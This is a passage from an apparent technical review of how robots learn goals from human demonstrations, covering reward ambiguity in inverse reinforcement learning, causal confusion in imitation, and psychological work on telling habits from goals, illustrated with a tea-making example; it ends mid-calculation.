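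Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from one situation to another when the person acts as demonstrated, $P_a$ the same table when the person takes action $a$ instead, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The demonstrated behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the discounted reward the person collects from each situation onwards by continuing to act as demonstrated. The inequality therefore means that departing once from the demonstrated actions never leads to more discounted future reward. Usually a whole region of rewards meets these conditions.

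Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, doesn't change what an optimal agent does in any environment. Amin and Singh compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. Other reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations took place but different behaviour elsewhere, so a robot that learns the wrong one can behave badly in a new environment.

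Real people don't always choose the best action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a demonstrator who takes better actions more often but every action sometimes, with a known number $\lambda$ setting the amount of randomness. This ought to help, since the frequencies show how strongly the person prefers one action to another. But even if the learner knows all the frequencies and how the environment works, it can pick any value $v(s)$ for each situation $s$ and find exactly one reward that fits:

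$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s).$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is how often the person takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that doing so leads to situation $s'$. With 50 situations and 4 actions, the reward consists of 200 numbers. The demonstrations fix 150 of them and leave 50 free.

In the staff kitchen, suppose people who have just stirred their tea tap the spoon 95% of the time and otherwise put it straight down. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the reward for tapping exceeds the reward for not tapping by

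$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}-0.9\,\Delta v=2.94-0.9\,\Delta v,$$

where $\Delta v$ is how much more the person values the situation after a tap than the situation without one. If $\Delta v$ is zero, people like the tap for its own sake. If it is 3.27, the tap itself is worth nothing, and people tap for the sake of what follows, such as a spoon that no longer drips on the counter. The clips provide the 95% but not $\Delta v$.

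Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect makes $v$ constant and so treats the demonstrator as short-sighted. In the tea example, this sets $\Delta v$ to zero. Unless something else restricts the reward, the most frequent action then gets the highest reward, and every habit looks like something people want.

### When the ambiguity does harm

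Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data of various kinds, and when it matters. A robot doesn't need to identify the true reward if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same behaviour. If the robot knows every optimal action in every situation and will work in the environment where the demonstrations took place, any reward that fits the data has the same optimal policies as the true one.

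Clips give less than that because they show only the situations the demonstrators visited. In other situations, the reward is almost unconstrained. The main restriction is that it must not make the demonstrators' choices look like mistakes, for example by placing a large reward where they could easily have reached it.

Comparisons can in principle do much better. If a judge repeatedly compares every possible pair of short stretches of behaviour, and errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the answers determine the reward of every possible event. A judge who never errs provides less information, because perfect choices show only the order of two stretches, while the error rate also shows how close they are in value. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. Unlike the complete set of comparisons that the result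 assumes, the feeding robot's comparisons hardly ever included a spoon that went past the mouth.

The ambiguity causes more trouble when a robot uses its reward in a new place. Suppose that pouring from the staff kitchen's kettle leaves bubbles on the tea half the time, at random. One possible reward ignores the bubbles, while another gives 5 points when there are bubbles and takes away 5 when there are none. Both average zero for pouring, so no behaviour in that kitchen can distinguish them. With a new kettle that makes bubbles 90% of the time, the second reward gives an average of 5 × 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 4 points per pour, so a robot with that reward might keep pouring just to make bubbles.

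The bonus could be any size, not just 5 points, so the average with the new kettle could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for actions whose effects differ between the two environments, if the reward can depend on an action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

### What a second environment adds

If an agent's behavior in one environment fits several possible rewards, an experimenter can change the environment and observe the agent again. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps another square, $y$, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to $x$. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent settles at $y$ when $y$ is 4 steps away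 and $x$ is 11, then $y$ must be rewarding. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no other rewards on the way, $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^{7}$, or 21%, as much as $x$. If the agent still prefers $x$ when $x$ is 10 steps away and $y$ is still 4, then $y$ is worth at most 26% as much.

Amin and Singh need very few experiments if they can fully control where each action leads. They first let the agent choose between pairs of situations, which halves the number of candidates for the best and worst each time. They then have it choose between each other situation for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds to find where its choice changes. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of situations to permitted error, so about 20 would be enough for 100 situations and an error of 1%. Amin and Singh call this much control unrealistic, and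 nobody has it over a kitchen.

They also ran a simulation in which an experimenter could change a maze only by building walls. Each maze had 100 squares, one worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the rest nothing. When the learner saw the agent's complete policy in a single maze, its largest error in estimating a square's value averaged more than 5 points, even with the best of over a thousand combinations of maze and learning settings. The learner did better when it also saw mazes chosen to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as possible.

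Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for their noisier demonstrators. Suppose two of them discount the future differently, or act in environments where the same actions have different effects. If these differences are varied enough, either the two policies determine a shared reward up to an added constant, or no reward fits both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the two environments. A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment, because people act differently when they have less time left. Cao and colleagues show that behavior under a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the learner knows what the final situation is worth, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied situations.

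These theorems all assume that people adjust to the new environment, but a habit is something people keep doing after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the company replaces its metal spoons with ones that never drip. Tapping now makes no difference to what follows, so $\Delta v$ is zero and how often people tap should depend only on what the tap is worth to them in itself. If people now tap half the time, the formula gives $\log(0.5/0.5)=0$, which is correct. If they still tap 95% of the time out of habit, it gives 2.94, and the learner infers that tapping is highly rewarding in itself. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely match the assumed model of choice, and leave the consequences to later work. That mismatch is a large part of the problem with habits. Changing the environment helps only if the learner's model of people allows for actions that they don't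 choose for their rewards.

### Why passive data hides the causes

Cloning a policy doesn't require a reward, but it does require identifying which parts of an observation cause the expert's action. Only a model with the right causal graph can predict the expert's response to every intervention. De Haan and colleagues prove this by considering interventions that set all the features by hand. The features that make no difference to the expert's action under these interventions are exactly the ones with no arrow to the action in the graph. Two models that make the same predictions for every such intervention therefore have the same arrows.

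The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. This assumption would fail if, for example, two influences cancelled exactly. The theorem also requires agreement about interventions, and recordings contain no interventions.

Standard programs for finding causal graphs in passive data test for independence. In this setting, a feature should count as a cause if it still carries information about the expert's action once the previous observation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar with the previous action planted as a cue. The two true causes and the planted cue were each informative about the next action on their own. Once the past was held fixed, the true causes carried only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information, and the planted cue carried 0.027 bits. The true value for the planted cue must be zero, since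 the previous action is part of what the test holds fixed, so its 0.027 bits can only be estimation error. Both true causes scored lower than that, so the program would identify no causes of the expert's actions.

The test fails because the car's previous position, speed and action fully determine its current position and speed. Once the past is known, the present adds no information, whether or not the expert is looking at it. This violates faithfulness, and de Haan and colleagues expect the same problem in many realistic tasks. One of their examples is a goal that stays on display throughout a task. Because the goal never changes, the current frame adds nothing to the previous one, and the test would indicate that the goal has no influence on what the expert does.

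Even the correct causal graph of people's actions would not show that tapping the spoon in the staff kitchen is only a habit. Practised people tap the spoon because the tea has just been stirred, and they would do so even if someone else had stirred it. A robot with a perfect causal model of their actions would therefore tap too. To leave the tap out, it would also need information about what tapping causes, specifically that it has no effect on anything people want.

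### When the demonstrator saw more than the learner

Bareinboim and colleagues note that the guarantees for cloning and for inverse reinforcement learning depend on the learner seeing what the expert saw. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, study what happens when the learner doesn't. Their example is drone recordings of motorway traffic, which show the speeds and positions of the cars. The drivers also respond to the tail light of the car in front, which is invisible from above.

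In a toy version, the traffic reading, the tail light and the action are each 0 or 1. The right action is 1 if the traffic reading and the tail light match and 0 if they differ. The driver sees both and always scores 1. The light is on half the time whatever the traffic reading is, so to a drone that sees only the traffic reading, the driver appears to choose 0 or 1 at random, each half the time. A learner that copies those frequencies perfectly scores 0.5 on average, and no other policy based on the traffic reading would do better.

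Zhang and colleagues give a test that uses a causal diagram to determine whether imitation can succeed. The learner needs a set of observations that accounts for every connection between the expert's action and the outcome, apart from the effect of the action itself. If such a set exists, a learner that copies how the expert acts given those observations will match the expert's performance. Otherwise, the diagram alone cannot guarantee success, although the particular probabilities in the data may still make it possible.

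Imitation fails in the tail light example because the light affects both what the driver does and how well that works out. If it affected only the driver, imitation would succeed. Suppose a robot learns to make tea from silent video of a practised tea maker, who waits for the kettle to click off. The click matters because it means the water has boiled, so the robot needs a visible substitute such as steam. If the same person taps the spoon whenever a certain song comes on the radio, the missing sound does no harm, because the song has no effect on the tea. The robot would tap at apparently random times and make equally good tea.

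The learner can pass the test without knowing the reward. It can match the expert's performance without finding out what the expert was trying to achieve, as long as the causal relationships in the diagram still hold.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to tasks with several actions by checking the last action first and working backwards. In a task with 1,000 steps, this means searching a diagram with thousands of variables, and the list of past observations to use gets longer at every step. Tagor and colleagues make the test practical by solving the problem for a short window of steps and reusing the answer throughout the task. The reused answer is correct if nothing from before the window directly influences the present and the causal relationships are the same at every step. Both conditions are reasonable for simulated physics, but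 the first would fail if a guest asked for no sugar before the window began and the tea maker remembered only at the last moment.

They combined the window with two existing methods that let the learner practise. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for every step in the expert's recordings and 0 for every step of the learner's own. IQ-Learn fits a value function whose implied reward is consistent with the expert's behaviour. They tested the combinations on the mazes described earlier and on a humanoid, which has a vibration sensor that tremors disturb instead of a compass. The causal versions ignored the misleading sensor. The table gives success rates after the disturbances changed.

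| Maze | Expert | SQIL, causal | SQIL, ordinary | IQ-Learn, causal | IQ-Learn, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 87.6% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| Four-legged robot, large | 55.9% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 19.1% | 2.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The results in the last row are too close to zero to interpret, but the gap in the other rows is very large. Before the disturbances changed, the ordinary versions had earned about as much reward as the causal ones, and sometimes more, because the misleading sensor then provided useful information. A trial run under the same conditions as the demonstrations would therefore not have revealed the problem.

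The policies didn't learn from the demonstrations that the compass was misleading. The method excluded the compass reading by using a diagram in which the reading influences nothing else, and Tagor and colleagues had the correct diagram because they built the simulation. Someone who films a real kitchen has to draw the diagram from their own knowledge, and a misplaced arrow could make the method keep a misleading cue or discard a useful one.

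### What a tie-break rests on

Hardly anyone who watched 200 people make tea would conclude that their goal was to run the tap. Viewers know things about people and tea that aren't in the clips, and a learner could have such knowledge too, as a prior. If its prior odds are 20:1 in favor of tea and the clips fit both goals equally well (a likelihood ratio of 1:1), its final odds are still 20:1, and it correctly favors tea. Ambiguous demonstrations therefore don't make learning hopeless, but the learner's answer comes entirely from the prior and is only as reliable as whatever the prior is based on.

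Many methods use simplicity to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell's rule selects a reward that makes the demonstrated actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty that favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. In Amin and Singh's maze, the sparsest explanation puts all the reward on $x$, and moving the walls can show that this is wrong. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one reward from the many that fit. Statisticians can then study the error in estimating that reward, but the rule doesn't ensure that it is the one people had in mind.

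Which explanation is simpler also depends on the inputs. If one input records contact between the spoon and the rim, "reward the tap" needs only that number, while "reward hot, drinkable tea" involves temperature, strength and how much is in the cup. A preference for simplicity then favours the habit. An engineer could make the two explanations equally simple by adding an input for drinkable tea, but would need to know already that drinkable tea mattered.

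De Haan and colleagues tested starting their search for the right graph with a preference for graphs with few causes, before the learner began to intervene by acting or by questioning the expert. This preference helped in the early stages on MountainCar but made little or no difference on Hopper, the one-legged robot, and nearly all the improvement came from the interventions.

Pretrained knowledge is a more promising way to tell habits from goals, because it can contain evidence from outside the demonstrations. The text and video used to train a large model probably include people who stir with sticks, drink from paper cups and never tap anything, which are discordant cases that the company's clips lack. Experiments would have to show whether a robot policy built on such a model uses this evidence. Even if it does, relying on the prior means assuming that the people in the clips want what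 most people want. That assumption gives the right answer about the cup's handle in an ordinary office, but the wrong one in the care home where a resident can grip only with the right hand. General training data is least likely to cover local needs of this kind.

Demonstrations can correct a bad prior if some of them show the tap or the tea without the other. A learner that starts with odds of 20:1 for the tap will favour tea after three such clips if each favours tea by 3:1, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is more than 20. If every clip shows both the tap and the tea, the odds stay at 20:1 for the tap however many clips the learner sees.

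## How can habits and conventions be told from what people want?

On video, someone who taps a spoon on purpose looks the same as someone who taps it out of habit. Psychologists tell the two apart by changing the circumstances and watching what happens. A habit is behaviour that a familiar context triggers and that continues regardless of how much the person currently values its outcome. A goal-directed action depends on knowing what it leads to, so the person does it less often when they stop wanting the result.

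### Spoiling the reward

In the 1980s, Adams, Dickinson and other researchers began to test for habits by outcome devaluation. They made the result of a learned action less desirable, then checked whether the action continued. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the most common procedure. Once an animal has learned to work for a food, the experimenter pairs that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. If the animal keeps working as before, the behaviour counts as a habit.

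*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version, in which mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test, the mice had 45 minutes to drink the flavour they had earned by pressing, and before another they had a different flavour, so each mouse could be compared with itself. Mice with little training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, which means their pressing was still goal-directed.

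The lever delivers nothing during such a test. If it did, an animal might stop pressing because pressing now had an unpleasant result, and that would weaken a habit too. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* shows the difference in animals that had received amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation. Some of them then learned to dislike the food. When pressing produced no food, these animals pressed about as much as the others but checked the food tray less often, so they had evidently learned that the food was bad. When pressing produced food again, those that had received no further drug pressed less.

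Switching the staff kitchen to non-drip spoons would be a devaluation test of tapping the spoon, but someone who kept tapping wouldn't necessarily be doing it out of habit. They might like the sound, or use it to tell a colleague that the tea is ready. The engineer has to guess which outcome to devalue, whereas a laboratory experimenter knows the outcome because they chose it.

Ordinary recordings seldom contain a test like this, because people make tea when they want it. Someone who has just drunk three cups stays at their desk and doesn't appear in the clips. The value of the outcome therefore hardly varies in the data, and any variation isn't visible on camera.

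### What infants and chimpanzees copy

Infants also have to work out which parts of a demonstration matter. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by leaning forward and pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free tried the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied.

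The proposed explanation was that infants take the adult's constraints into account. Suppose an adult who only wants light turns it on with her head one time in a hundred when her hands are free, and every time when they are full. An adult who specifically wants to use her head does so every time. A head touch with free hands is then 100:1 evidence that she wants to use her head, while a head touch with full hands does not change the odds.

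Three groups repeated the experiment, in Leipzig (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012, *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*), Budapest (Király, Csibra and Gergely, *Beyond rational imitation*) and Linköping (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*). The table shows how many infants copied the head touch.

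| Experiment | Infants | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 69% | 21% |
| Leipzig | 28 | 71% | 29% |
| Budapest, adult addresses the infant | 34 | 65% | 24% |
| Linköping | 63 | 46% | 46% |

Beisert and colleagues suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants. With another group, the adult wore it during five minutes of play beforehand, so it was no longer new. Her hands were still occupied, yet 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch. If the infants had been reasoning about her constraints, they should have rarely copied it, because they had more time to see that she couldn't use her hands.

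Distraction does not easily explain the Budapest results, however. When infants watched from about two metres away and the adult ignored them, the difference between free and occupied hands disappeared, even though the infants looked at the demonstration for about as long. Király and colleagues now think that infants who are spoken to expect to be taught how people use the lamp. They also concede that the original explanation was close to unfalsifiable, because both copying and not copying could count as rational. In Linköping the adult neither shivered nor mentioned the cold, which may be why the blanket made no difference there.

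Paulus and colleagues propose that infants copy more readily when the adult's posture matches their own. Infants put their hands on the table to lean forward, as the adult did when her hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that other explanations fit those results.

Whether or not infants make the inference about constraints, it is sound, and a machine could use it. Someone who stirs with a wooden stick because all the spoons are in the dishwasher hasn't shown a preference for sticks. The inference helps less with habits. Practised tea makers could easily skip tapping the spoon but don't, so a learner that reasons this way would conclude that they do it on purpose.

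Another approach is to drop actions that have no effect on the result. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested this with two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. A person poked a tool into a hole in the top of the box, where a barrier stopped it from doing anything useful, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out a reward.

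Six young chimpanzees started with the opaque box, and a median of 59% of their tool insertions went into the useless hole. This fell to 6% when they moved to the clear box. Another six started with the clear box and had a median of 0%, which rose only to 8% when they moved to the opaque one. In separate tests, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that couldn't, so they probably understood that poking the top of the clear box was pointless.

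Sixteen children, mostly three or four years old, copied the useless steps with both boxes, even though the demonstrator left the room while they tried. Adults do this too. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo, and a confederate posing as a visitor opened it. The children and adults who watched did not know they were in an experiment, and most of them copied every useless step.

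Children who copy unnecessary steps may have misunderstood which steps mattered, an explanation that *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls the causal confusion account. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* points out that an observer may not realize a step is useless even when the box is transparent. But Király and colleagues cite a study by Kenward in which preschoolers copied actions they had already found to be unnecessary, because they took the actions for norms.

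Those children may have been right. Király and colleagues note that eating with cutlery is harder than eating with one's hands, which children prefer. A robot that dropped every step without an effect on the food would stop using forks, but one that copied everything would keep the tap as well as the forks.

### Comparing demonstrators

Recordings of several people contain evidence that recordings of one person lack. Habits differ from person to person, so a behaviour that all good demonstrators share is more likely to belong to the task. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, build this idea into the expert-versus-agent classifier. For each source of recordings $e$, training minimises

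$$L_e(D)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_e(w\,D)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2},$$

where $L_e$ is the classifier's error on recordings from that source, $D$ is its output and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier $w$ always equals 1. The derivative measures how much one source's recordings would gain if the classifier became more or less confident.

Suppose Anna taps her spoon and Ben doesn't, and the classifier treats tapping as a sign of expertise. It would do better on Anna's recordings with more confidence in that sign and better on Ben's with less. Both derivatives are far from zero, so the classifier incurs a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by relying on features that are equally informative about both people.

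Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested this on a simple task in which an agent moves to a target, using two imitation methods, four amounts of classifier training and four penalty strengths. Each expert first visited its own intermediate point, a reasonable stand-in for a personal habit. The penalised version beat the ordinary one in 16 of the 32 combinations, which doesn't support their description of the benefit as consistent. The best of the four penalty strengths won seven of eight comparisons, but the best of four would win about six even if the penalty had no effect.

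The penalty did better on simulated robots. With a training method that reuses old practice data, it raised a four-legged robot's average score from 2,163 to 4,291, about the expert's level. However, the varied sources needed here came from the learner's own earlier attempts, so the result provides little evidence about human habits.

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, apply the same penalty to reward learning, where it has a particularly simple form. If the reward adds up a set of learned features $\varphi$, the penalty for demonstrator $e$ is

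$$\left\|\,\mathbb{E}_{e}[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi]\,\right\|^2.$$

For each person, the penalty is the squared gap between how often a feature occurs in their recordings and how often it occurs in the behaviour that the reward predicts. If Anna always shows a feature and Ben never does, and the predicted behaviour includes it a fraction $q$ of the time, the total penalty is $(1-q)^2+q^2$. Its minimum is 0.5, at $q=0.5$. The network can reduce the penalty further only by shrinking the feature, which also shrinks the feature's influence on the reward.

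| Feature | Anna | Ben | Lowest total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tea | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tap, Anna's habit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Handle to the right, a rule of the building | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warming the cup, which Ben's guests want | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The method deals correctly with the tea and the tap. It also keeps the handle because everyone follows the rule about trays, whether or not that rule still serves a purpose. And it penalizes Ben's concern for his guests just as it penalizes Anna's tap. Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that all the experts perform the same task well and share its true goal. The penalty works against any further goal that only some of them have.

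Adding people who learned from one another does not help much either. The practised tea makers in the staff kitchen all learned the tap from colleagues, so watching twenty of them would reveal little more about it than watching one. Watching a single person from another building might reveal more.

In a small grid world, Ovinnikov and colleagues had several groups of experts cross to the same side by different routes. The ordinary method rewarded the routes themselves. With the penalty, the reward rose in the direction all the groups were heading. On simulated robots, the researchers learned a reward, changed the robot's body mass and trained a new policy from scratch. The table shows that policy's average score on the true reward. GAIL is Ho and Ermon's method, and AIRL is a related method designed to produce a reusable reward. The smoothness penalty discourages abrupt changes in the classifier's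 output and does not depend on who made each recording.

| Method and robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| AIRL, Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| AIRL, HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| GAIL, Walker2d | 328 | 553 | 1,173 |
| GAIL, Hopper | 1,638 | 1,832 | 2,637 |
| GAIL, HalfCheetah | 886 | 1,404 | 2,366 |

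With AIRL, smoothness accounts for most of the improvement, so the comparison between experts may have contributed little. The comparison seems to matter more with GAIL, although the scores vary widely between runs. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each robot, and the best value depended heavily on the task.

The bigger limitation is that the demonstrations for each robot came from one trained policy, with random noise added to some of its actions. Noise averages out over a long recording, but a habit doesn't, because it recurs every time. The grid world is therefore better evidence about habits than the robots are, though nobody doubted that the routes there were optional.

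### Keeping the style instead of discarding it

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, give each style of demonstration a reward of its own,

$$R_i=R_0+\alpha_i S_i,$$

where $R_0$ is a task reward that all the demonstrators share, $S_i$ covers the preferences peculiar to style $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. Training penalises large values of $S_i$. If twenty people tap, explaining the tap through their separate styles incurs twenty penalties, while putting it in the shared reward incurs none. A universal convention therefore still ends up in $R_0$. But Ben's care for his guests goes into his style reward, where an engineer can find it and decide to keep it.

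Chen and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots with known rewards. One balanced a pole in 20 styles, and the other moved forward by hopping or crawling. The shared reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true task reward for the pole and 0.943 for the moving robot. Ordinary AIRL, trained on all the styles together, had correlations of 0.51 and 0.89. These conditions favoured the method, because Chen and colleagues produced the styles by adding a preference for variety to the task reward, which is the structure their method assumes.

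They also asked ten people to guide a robot arm through table tennis strokes, using a push, a slice or topspin. The robot learned all three styles and hit 83% of the balls after 30 minutes of training on each. The shared reward averaged 1.48 for the successful demonstrations and 1.28 for versions that the researchers had altered so that the ball didn't go back. The learner had a label for the stroke each person was using, but nobody supplies such labels for habits that people don't know they have.

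### Modelling the person's mistakes

A learner can also include a person's weaknesses in its model of how they choose. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this with a form of inverse planning that searches for the combination of preferences, beliefs and biases that best explains what someone did. One of the biases is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $u$ that is $d$ steps away feels worth $u/(1+kd)$, for some constant $k$.

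Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The café is worth 10 to them and the doughnut 6, with $k=1$. At the start, the café is five steps away and feels worth 10/6, or 1.67, while the doughnut is three steps away and feels worth 6/4, or 1.5. At the door of the shop, the doughnut feels worth 6 and the café, two steps further on, only 3.33. A learner that assumes steady preferences would conclude that this person prefers doughnuts, while one that allows for the bias can recover the preference for the café.

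Modeling a habit requires a different addition. Suppose a fraction $h$ of people's choices are automatic taps and the rest follow the usual rule, in which the log odds of tapping equal the reward for it. The table shows what the learner infers for different values of $h$ in the earlier example, where people still tap 95% of the time with non-drip spoons.

| Assumed share of automatic taps | Taps among deliberate choices | Inferred reward for tapping |
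|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.94 | 17% | −1.61 |

All four rows predict the same 95%. If the engineer sets $h$ slightly too high, the robot concludes that people dislike a tap they don't care about. The main objection to modelling biases is that a wrong model of the person gives wrong preferences, and a good fit to the recordings doesn't show that the model is right. Leaving habits out is no safer, because that amounts to choosing the first row.

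Better evidence about $h$ requires changes that affect habits and deliberate choices differently. If someone taps in the staff kitchen but not at home, with the same spoons, the surroundings probably trigger the tap. If pay or praise for not tapping makes no immediate difference, that also points to a habit. A learner could estimate $h$ from such cases if the recordings contained enough of them and identified the person in each.

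### Conventions that people want

Even a perfect estimate of $h$ wouldn't tell a robot what to copy, because a devaluation test shows how a person produces a behaviour but not whether they approve of it. Many drivers, for example, fasten their seat belts out of habit and are glad that they do.

Keeping to one side of the road is a problem for every method so far. A British driver on an empty road keeps left even though it brings no benefit at that moment, so the behaviour looks like a habit. Comparing drivers within Britain would preserve it, because they all do it. Adding recordings from France would give "drives on the left" a value of 1 in one country and 0 in the other, and the invariance penalty would work against it as it did against Anna's tap. The car could then learn no preference between the two sides, which would be lethal.

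The penalty would have the right effect on another feature, "drives on the same side as everyone else", which has a value of 1 in both countries. So comparing demonstrators can work for this convention if the learner represents it with that feature. An intervention would also show that the convention matters, since a single car on the wrong side is likely to cause a crash.

Clinking glasses before a drink and bowing in greeting, two examples from *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, affect how other people feel but not the physical result. The drink tastes the same without the clink. A recording shows the social effect only if someone leaves out the gesture and someone else visibly minds.

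The tap could be like that too. In one office it may be a tic that colleagues have stopped noticing, while in another it may be how the tea maker tells people that the tea is ready, and they would miss it. If the clips from the two offices match, no statistic computed from them can distinguish these cases, as with the cup's handle in the office and the care home. Engineers can look up the traffic law to learn which side of the road to drive on, but somebody in the office has to tell them whether the tap matters.

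## Which changes to training reduce the reliance?

Engineers who can't question the demonstrators further can still change how a policy learns from the existing recordings. They can hide some inputs, limit what information the network retains from the inputs, direct its attention, or leave out some demonstrations. If a cue and the goal always occur together, the change must add a preference that the recordings don't contain, often from an engineer who already suspects a particular cue.

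### Hiding inputs during training

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a driving policy for the self-driving car company Waymo on about 60 days of human driving. The policy received an overhead picture of the road, the traffic lights, other road users and the planned route, and a trail of dots marking the car's own positions over the last eight seconds. A driver who is about to stop at a stop sign has usually begun to slow down already, so the spacing of the dots predicts the stop about as well as the sign does. A policy that relied on the dots would never start to slow down on its own. Bansal and colleagues therefore erased the trail in a random half of the training examples, leaving only the current position, so that the policy had to predict the stop from the rest of the picture.

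The finished policy behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenes with a stop sign and in 20 without one, and it also drove a real car. But every version that Bansal and colleagues tested used this dropout, so their results don't show how much it contributed. Dropout alone clearly wasn't enough, since a policy with no other additions hit a parked car in about half of 20 test scenes and never recovered when it started away from the centre of the lane. Bansal and colleagues largely fixed these failures by adding artificial swerves to the recordings and penalising collisions and driving off the road. They had also removed long stretches in which the car stood still, which probably reduced the inertia problem.

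Hiding the past harms performance when the policy needs that information. Without the trail, the ChauffeurNet policy's predictions of how far along the road the car would be next were very uncertain, because speed can't be determined from a single position. The harm was much greater in Wen and colleagues' simulated robots, where the policy needed the earlier observation to calculate speed. Dropout on that observation cut the average reward from 820 to 406 in HalfCheetah and from 1,750 to 830 in Ant, a four-legged robot.

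An engineer who doesn't know which input is misleading can hide random parts of the observation. De Haan and colleagues tried this on the tasks where they had added the previous action as a cue. It helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but in only one of the three Atari games, UpNDown.

A cue in an image usually covers many neighbouring pixels, so the policy can still use it when a few of them are hidden. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, hide whole objects instead. They first train a network to compress each image into a grid of codes chosen from a list of 512. Patches that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong or the digits of the score, tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, each code has a 50% chance of being dropped from the image, which hides all the patches with that code together.

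Park and colleagues tested the method, called OREO, on 27 Atari games with the previous action displayed as a digit. They measured scores on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human gets 100%. Plain cloning averaged 73.2%, dropout on individual units 79.0%, dropout on square blocks 91.7% and OREO 105.6%. A few games with very high scores raise these averages. The median rose only from 44.1% with plain cloning to 51.2% with OREO.

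A small calculation shows why this kind of dropout helps and why it doesn't remove the cue. Suppose a cause and a cue always have the same value in the recordings, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct action equals that value. The policy predicts the action by giving the cause a weight $w_1$ and the cue a weight $w_2$. Without dropout, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, even if all the weight is on the cue. If training hides each input half the time and doubles the inputs that remain, the average squared error is

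$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+w_1^2+w_2^2,$$

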